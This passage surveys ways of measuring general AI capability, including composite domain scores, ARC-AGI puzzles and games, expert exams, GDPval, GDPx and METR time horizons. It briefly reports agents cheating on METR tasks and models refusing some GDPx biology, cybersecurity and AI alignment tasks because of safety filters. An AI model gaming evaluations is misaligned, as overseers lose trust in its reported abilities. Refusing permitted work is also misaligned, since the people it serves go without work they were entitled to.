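Here s_i is the percentage score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Low scores count for more as p falls. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses its limit there, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward negative infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

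Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 810/10, or 81%. Its geometric mean is 0%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. A system that scored 81% in every domain would get 81% from both. Since any one choice of p is hard to defend, Fourati also averages AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = (1/2) ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

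| Measure | Nine domains at 90%, one at 0% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 81 | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 73 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated score | 32 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's figure of 58 for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total of 57 in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 despite its zero for memory storage, because Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down. The size of that replacement is arbitrary, and making it a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean to about 8. Keeping the zero would reduce the geometric mean to 0, but would lower the integrated score only from 24 to about 22.

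A single gap still lowers the integrated score sharply. If zero is counted as zero, a system with perfect marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would get about 36%, less than a system that scored 40% in everything. Whether the first system should rank lower depends on the task. A translator who forgot every document overnight could still translate well, but a social worker who forgot every family could not do the job. It also depends on whether something outside the model, such as a file of notes, can replace the missing ability. Fourati argues that nothing can, but the evidence comes mainly from people, who can't have a component added.

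Small improvements in the weakest domain have large effects on these measures. Fourati simulated a model that scored 30% for memory storage and matched GPT-5 in every other domain. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 61, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Hendrycks and colleagues had also averaged narrower abilities within each domain. When Fourati used geometric means there instead, GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from 60% to nearly zero and its score for reasoning fell from 70% to 19%. The total therefore depends on the averaging rule used within domains and across them, and no experiment has established which rule is correct in either case.

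Fourati offers some outside evidence for the integrated score, but it is weak. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's integrated score of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's integrated score of 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. However, a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it, and easier puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean. Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks for newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and again found that models with similar averages differed in how evenly they performed. Those benchmarks don't cover the ten domains, so the results are not updated AGI scores.

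The two papers take similar positions on the use of a single score. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that their total score "could be misleading", for example if a system scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory. They recommend publishing each domain's score along with the total. Fourati also accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence.

### Profiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of which they treat as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of these at once. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they count attention and metacognition as faculties in their own right, and they recommend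 recording processing speed separately from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

The protocol proposed by Burnell and colleagues begins with a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. A representative sample of adults with a secondary education then does the same tasks. This baseline is lower than the skilled adults of the 2023 scale or the highly proficient person of the ten-domain score. It also uses people's actual results, whereas the ten-domain score mostly uses fixed pass marks. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with people. The profile includes an estimate of the uncertainty for each faculty, since a model can give very different answers to the same task on different attempts.

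Most people would score below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the actual share is higher, but still a minority. A system that scored above the median on all ten would therefore have a more even profile than a typical person, which is one reason to be cautious about treating a single low score as proof that a system is not general.

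The two frameworks could also rate the same agent differently. Burnell and colleagues test how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of the mechanism, and count built-in tools as part of the system. An agent whose harness saves notes and reads them back a week later could do well on their memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes another contortion, since they say retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for integrated memory.

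So far the DeepMind framework is a plan for measurement. The paper's three profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues report no scores for real ones. They consider existing benchmarks useful for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but find large gaps in those for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026 they were working with academic researchers to develop tests that would fill these gaps. Until those tests exist, nobody can draw a full profile of any model.

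### Do tests made for people work on machines?

Melanie Mitchell's objection to giving machines bar exams also applies to psychological tests. People who do well on Raven's matrices tend to do well on other mental tests, but a machine with the same score may not. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may lack construct validity when a computer takes them, and said researchers should check each test before using it.

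Several tasks in the ten-domain battery show how this can happen. One asks how many times the letter "r" appears in "raspberry". This tests spelling in a child, but a language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, so it may fail because of the form of its input. GPT-4 got no points for such tasks, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to how it processes text. Other tasks are too easy for a model. Repeating a short list of words and numbers strains a person's memory, but the list stays in a model's input while it answers. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text.

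In the Stroop test, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in blue, because they can't help reading the word. To earn a point for naming things quickly, a system must keep this delay under 90 milliseconds. A program that looked only at the colour would pass easily, even if it was slow to find the names of things.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of the objection by testing many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring one from another. They accept that reasoning puzzles predict other abilities in people but may not do so in AI systems. They therefore give reasoning the same 10% weight as every other domain, and they describe the equal weights as agnostic about what matters most in a machine.

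Equal weights are less neutral than this suggests, because they depend on how the domains are divided, and that division comes from research on people. Memory accounts for three of the ten domains: working memory, storage and retrieval. Someone who started from how computers work might combine them into one, leaving eight domains and raising GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65% with no change in its abilities. Fourati's measure has a related problem, because it relies on the observation that uneven abilities usually go with impairment in people, whereas language models have been uneven from the start.

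A test can also fail because a model has memorised the answers, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues handle better. They recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones. They also define each ability by describing the task, so a high score on an existing dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient. A model that had memorised a set of travel-planning problems would still have to plan a new trip. However, graders must use their judgment, and two of them could reasonably award different scores.

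Burnell and colleagues are more cautious about applying human psychology to machines. They think some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have abilities with no human counterpart, such as taking in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They handle this by comparing results. For example, a system should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. This works when both can attempt the same task, but it doesn't show that they use the same ability to succeed.

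Researchers could find out by comparing many AI systems. If those with low scores for planning also failed at long projects, and those with low scores for social cognition failed in negotiations, there would be some reason to trust the tests, regardless of how the systems work internally. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many capabilities rise with the amount of computation used in training. That makes the comparison harder, because larger models may improve at both planning tests and long projects even if neither depends on the other. Researchers would need systems with similar overall ability but different weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter for real-world work, but acknowledge that the studies needed to show this have not yet been done.

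## Definitions by how efficiently a system learns

Scores for jobs or mental faculties measure what a system can do on the day of the test, not how much training it took to get there or how long the system would need to learn something new. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child can do much less but adapts quickly to new situations. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it after a very long time may show only that the solver tried every possible answer. They see intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as fast as the problem allows.

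### Universal intelligence

After comparing many psychologists' definitions, Legg and Hutter settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts and receives feedback, including an animal or a very simple program. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

π stands for the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) for its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment, a set of rules that determine what the agent perceives and how much reward it gets. Chess against a particular opponent is an environment, and so is a box with two buttons, one of which gives a reward. V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1 in any environment. The Σ denotes a sum over every such environment that a computer could simulate.

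K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for 1/1,024 as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. An agent that works out the rules early usually collects more reward, although the formula has no separate term for speed of learning.

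Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and finding K(μ) would mean ruling out every shorter program, but no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe Υ as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computation brings an estimate closer to the true value but never shows how close it is. They estimated Υ by testing agents in environments generated by a random sample of small programs. The AGI Society lists a related proposal, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test of José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which also generates its environments automatically and accommodates agents of different speeds.

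The result also depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine, like changing the programming language, alters each K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose only two environments mattered, and agent P collected 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, while agent Q did the opposite. P's score would be about seven times Q's on a machine where A takes 5 bits and B takes 10, and Q's would be about seven times P's on a machine where those lengths are swapped.

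*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting does have odd consequences. Success in a simulated office would add practically nothing to Υ because the simulation would need an enormous program, while tiny abstract games would determine most of the score. But an agent that did well in all the tiny games would need a general ability to learn, which would probably help it in the office too.

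### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

Υ takes no account of how an agent came by its abilities. A program whose authors wrote the right moves into it gets the same credit as one that found them by playing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes this history central to a different definition. The argument has four premises:

1. A system's skill at a task comes from its priors (what it knows from the start), its experience, and its ability to generalise from them.
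2. With unlimited priors or training data, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a given task.
3. High skill at a task therefore doesn't show that a machine can generalise.
4. Intelligence is the ability to handle situations for which neither the system nor its makers prepared.

Chollet concludes that intelligence should mean efficiency at acquiring skills, relative to priors and experience, over a stated range of tasks.

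The account of where skill comes from is hard to dispute, since Deep Blue's skill at chess came largely from its programmers. Chollet argues that playing chess well still seems to show intelligence because a person must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other tasks. That inference fails for a machine that got its skill another way.

Developers can most easily use training data to give a system skill at a task when they can produce huge numbers of examples and check the answers automatically, as with chess positions or short programs. This is much harder for running a school, because each year brings problems that no collection of examples contains, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. Training data is also never unlimited in practice, because producing and checking it costs money.

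The argument that a system can be skilled without being able to generalise is strongest for a single narrow task, because developers can train or program the system for that task directly. Chollet makes an exception for a task that itself consists of learning new skills across a broad range. Even without that exception, breadth weakens the argument. A developer could in theory train a system separately for each of a thousand unrelated skills, but as the number of skills grows, general ability eventually becomes the likelier explanation, especially if the tasks were secret. The argument is therefore a strong objection to using chess ratings as a measure of general ability, and a much weaker objection to using a large, varied, private test.

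Defining intelligence as the ability to handle the unforeseen is a choice that no experiment could prove right. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything people intuitively mean by the word. If two doctors are equally good but one needed twice as much training, Chollet's definition rates the slower learner as less intelligent, other things being equal, though few patients would care about the difference. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when people only want a system to do the task as first specified. Learning efficiency matters more when the task will change or the system will have to take on others.

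Chollet also gives a formal measure, which roughly divides the generalisation each task demands by the priors and experience the system used, then averages over the tasks. These quantities are again lengths of programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. For a language model, they would be hard to estimate even roughly, because nobody knows how much of its training text is relevant to a given task. Chollet therefore proposed a benchmark that keeps priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone, so that differences in skill would reflect differences in efficiency.

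### From puzzles to games

The benchmark was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. A typical puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. In the first grid of each pair, green cells form crooked outlines on a black background. In the second, the outlines are the same, but any black cells they completely enclose have turned yellow. The solver then gets a new grid, where some of the outlines have gaps, and must produce the matching second grid cell by cell. A solver who concluded that all black cells near green ones turn yellow would get it wrong.

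These puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans because it kept only puzzles that at least two testers had solved. This doesn't mean a typical person would solve them all.

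Developers seem to have found a way to gain skill through extensive practice even on ARC's puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the newest version, describes how a model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few test puzzles would be very different from everything it had practised. As evidence, the paper reports that ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. The model had evidently been trained on ARC material. This doesn't show how much that material raised its score, and ARC Prize leaves open whether the training was deliberate.

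In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch. Its only training data was about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde thinks data-efficient systems still have room to improve on the benchmark, leaving aside language models and systems that train on large amounts of synthetic data. By Chollet's definition, that 44% might represent more intelligence than a much higher score from a model trained on most of the internet.

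ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and ARC Prize deliberately made those harder than the public ones and made them work differently. To check that two games were distinct, it tested whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

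The scoring rule compares an AI system with people on each level:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the human baseline. Ten members of the public try each game, and ARC Prize ranks those who finish a level by how few actions they used. The baseline is the middle finisher's count, or the slower of the two middle ones if the number of finishers is even. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating a result. (The text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, although the printed formula squares the cap and gives 132%.)

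Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, and the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. This ranking suits a measure of efficient learning, but an employer would usually prefer the system that finished.

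Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation does not count, so a system can try thousands of moves in its own model of the game before making one. The score therefore measures how sparingly a system uses experience of the game, which is part of Chollet's definition. It does not include computing costs or the training the system had before playing.

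That paper also argues that perception, rather than planning, determines success in the games. ARC Prize designed them to test reasoning and thinks it can rule perception out. On a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% in a harness built at Duke University, although it received the grids in the same form both times. But the harness lets a model run code on earlier frames, which could help it read them as well as plan, so the comparison doesn't rule perception out.

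### Scores since 2019

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely improved for years. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year, a competition entry scored 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also did much better than earlier language models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

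ARC-AGI-3 lasted an even shorter time. The table gives scores on its semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. The first column of scores comes from the standard harness, in which a model keeps only its own notes. The second comes from a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The March figures come from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the July figure from OpenAI, the September figures from ARC Prize and the December figures from Faisal.

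| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

An average person would score below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that human testers averaged 48% on the public games. People who get stuck receive nothing for the levels they miss, which lowers the average. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is higher, but it comes from the private games, which are harder, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

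### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
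| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The adapter mattered more than effort did, since Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. At the "none" setting there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain may have come from how the adapter handles long conversations. ARC Prize's results don't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from that of handling long conversations.

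In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline counts only people who finished, so Astra beat the typical successful player. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. However, Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

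In its notes on s5i5, a game with a rotating hub and mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, Astra invented a compact notation for the moves it planned, the state of the mechanisms and the location of each control. It played tu93 in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. It wrote one program to find paths through the maze, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols.

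### Which score measures the model

A model needs software, called a harness, to play the games, and the harness determines what the model can remember. Both scores therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. OpenAI had objected to ARC Prize's official harness in July, when it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

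The comparison with people supports using the adapter, because human testers could remember the reasoning behind their last move. However, they did not have a code interpreter or a scratch pad, so Astra played under easier conditions in PRO-LONG than they did. OpenAI also trains its models to use retained reasoning and sells them with that feature. Customers learn little about the product from a test without it, and such a test may penalise a model for relying on something it would normally have.

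ARC Prize uses a minimal setup because a harness can contain its builder's knowledge of the test. Researchers hired to build general harnesses using three public games produced some that worked very well on certain other games and not at all on the rest. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the game tr87 but 0% on another, bp35. In Chollet's terms, the skill came from the engineers rather than from the model's ability to learn. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which agents record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files that survive when the context window fills up. The system is built around an open model, runs offline on one graphics card, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single component, so it is hard to say how much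 of the adapting the model did itself.

OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no information about the games. The Next Web notes that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer. It therefore seems fair, on Chollet's definition, to credit the 99.9% to Astra as people use it. Burnell and colleagues, who favour testing whole systems, would presumably accept that number too.

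The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same interface. It is also the score to compare with Sol's 7.8%. Many reports, including The Next Web's, initially compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which mixes an improvement in the model with a change of harness. The choice of harness can also affect which model seems to be ahead. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with an adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both types of score. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which would require it to identify what to write down.

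### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize said of Astra's results that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, but its benchmark covers games designed to take people about 20 minutes. A new job may take months to learn, and its goals may change in that time without anyone announcing it.

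The argument about buying skill also applies to ARC-AGI-3. Developers can train on imitations of the 25 games that ARC Prize has published, and the large prizes give them a reason to. The differences between public and private games make that less effective, but outsiders can't tell how much similar practice a commercial model has had. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, was impressed that Astra built explicit models of the games. But how robust that ability is remains unknown, and Marcus considers this the key question.

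ARC Prize calls the gap between people and machines a moving target, and it has responded to progress on each benchmark by building a harder one. Building harder benchmarks follows from the definition and doesn't change it. A machine is not AGI in this sense if there is even one skill that people learn easily and it doesn't, and no finite number of successes can rule out such a skill. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test for such a skill with tasks that require new ideas.

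## Tests made from exam questions and paid work

ARC Prize's games don't test knowledge of the world. Most other well-known benchmarks first tested it with exam-style questions, because a computer can mark the answers. As models mastered one exam after another, researchers combined the results into indices and began to build tests from paid work.

### Expert questions

For several years the standard exam was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to professional level. Once the best models scored above 90%, it could barely distinguish between them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents a replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. It has 2,500 questions, some with images, across dozens of subjects, and its makers wrote the questions to test the limits of expert knowledge.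 GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% using tools, according to the AGI Society.

The exam is narrower than its name suggests. The Conversation (2026) points out that mathematics makes up 41% of it, and that physics, biology and computer science account for much of the rest. A model that answered only the mathematics questions correctly would score 41%. The Conversation concludes that the result is almost no help in choosing a model for writing, project management or customer service.

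FrontierMath covers only mathematics, but in more depth. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, had mathematicians write new problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, is close to research mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which OpenAI calls saturation. Epoch has a separate collection of unsolved problems.

### Combined indices

Because single exams saturate so quickly, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks. It uses a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope *a*:

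expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from published results, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models' results link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

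Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate indices for the two subjects, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* gave the overall record in November 2026 as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, and by then put Astra at 169. Astra's score presumably rose because new results changed the estimate, not because the model had improved.

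*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues against reading much into the size of such differences. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but a small difference in score can reflect a huge difference in ability, or the reverse. For example, going from 0% to 1% of attempts producing a scientific breakthrough matters far more than going from 1% to 2%. This objection doesn't affect Epoch's rankings, but it is a reason against using the index to judge whether progress is speeding up, because that requires a point at 170 to represent as much progress as a point at 130.

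A high rank also doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. Epoch tried the two models at the top of its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and neither met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to sample paid work directly. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and film editors. These are the occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, leaving out those that consist mainly of physical work.

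Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for something a client or manager could use, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. One professional and the model each complete the task. A second professional in the same occupation then picks the better version or declares a tie, without being told which is which. The blinding is probably imperfect, since people who use AI often learn to recognise a model's style.

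GDPval's main score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. When it appeared in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. EconoTimes (2026) noted that without a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, it remains open whether Astra meets the standard for economic work in OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

Because ties count in the model's favour, 50% doesn't mark equality. If two equally good accountants tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win another 40% and so score 60%. But 83% is well above what ties could plausibly explain. It means that professionals usually thought the model's work at least as good as an experienced colleague's, on tasks where somebody had already written out the request and attached the files. (When the researchers shortened the requests, results got worse.)

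The 83% figure does not mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of the work in these occupations, let alone in the economy. The test has the same number of tasks for every occupation, however many people work in it, and the professionals chose tasks that suited a test. The figure also treats all losses alike. In the other 17% of comparisons, the model's version might have had a clumsy layout or an error that would have made the client lose a lawsuit.

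### Should a test sample work by its share of GDP?

Two newer benchmarks test agents on longer tasks that use software. Agents' Last Exam draws on many professional fields, while AutomationBench consists of business workflows. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those scores are far below Astra's 97.6% on research-level mathematics, but the benchmarks have different standards, so the gap doesn't prove that Astra finds office work harder.

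In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam sample the wrong fields. Both tests choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations. Kan and colleagues argue that AI's effects are very unevenly spread across the economy, and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models even now. They conclude that anyone tracking the best models should look at the fields where those models will matter most.

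Kan and colleagues' own benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields, such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, but leaves out government and real estate. They made its 206 tasks with 14 specialist data suppliers. The best model scored 12% when GDPx came out at the start of November 2026. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Safety filters stop both models from attempting certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, so some of their lost points don't reflect a lack of skill. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those fields and accept that either ranking could be the correct one.

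Which tasks a benchmark should sample depends on what it is meant to measure. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and a benchmark that leaves out most of the economy can't test a claim that broad. GDPx is better for finding out which model is strongest on very hard problems, and its scores are low enough to leave room to distinguish between future models. But it depends more on the judgment of its makers, who decided which fields count as valuable and sell analysis to people who work in some of them.

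A sector's share of GDP is also a rough guide to how much work people do in it. Real estate is one of the largest sectors in America mainly because GDP includes rent, even an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Little of that rent is payment for labour. Weighting occupations by total wages or hours would come closer to what the charter describes, but it would still have the problem that prices change once machines do the work.

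### How METR measures a time horizon

GDPval compares finished work but doesn't show how a model's results change as tasks get longer. METR introduced a measure for this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. The horizon measures difficulty, not the time the model spends, which is usually several times shorter.

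METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR estimates them.
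3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

If the curve uses the logarithm of task length, it can be written as

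p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/β). With β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.5 it is only a sixteenth.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's report, which gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of about 5.5 implies a β of roughly 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the result, because no agent could reach 99% if mistakes in the set-up made 2% of the tasks impossible.

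### The latest estimates

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures may not be Astra's, because 12 hours is also METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and METR's November 2026 update suggests a much longer horizon. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

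| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | |
| GPT-6 Astra, according to Huxiu | about 12 h | 70 min |
| GPT-6 Astra, according to Faisal | about a working week | |

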